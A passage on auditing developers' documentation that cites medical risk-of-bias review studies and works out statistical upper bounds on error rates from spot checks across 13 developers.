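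The first two take little effort, and there is a precedent in medicine, where Minozzi, Banzi and colleagues (2020) posted the database behind their agreement study of RoB 2. Without such records, outsiders may not know whether raters followed their own method. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* cites a study of 208 published reviews that could not determine this for 34% of the reviews.

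The recalculated totals should appear automatically, because researchers often plan such checks and then skip them. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* found that 70% of 100 sampled Cochrane reviews included plans to test how much their results depended on the risk-of-bias judgements, but only a minority included the tests themselves.

Spot checks are the most expensive item because they require developers to open their records. Even a clean result needs careful wording. If auditors check n randomly chosen disclosures and find none false, the share of false ones could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as:

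1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five checks at each of 13 developers make 65 in all. If every check finds the documentation accurate, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.5% for the group but 45% for any single developer. A project could use such checks to support a claim about the industry, but it would need many more at one company to support a claim about that company's documents.
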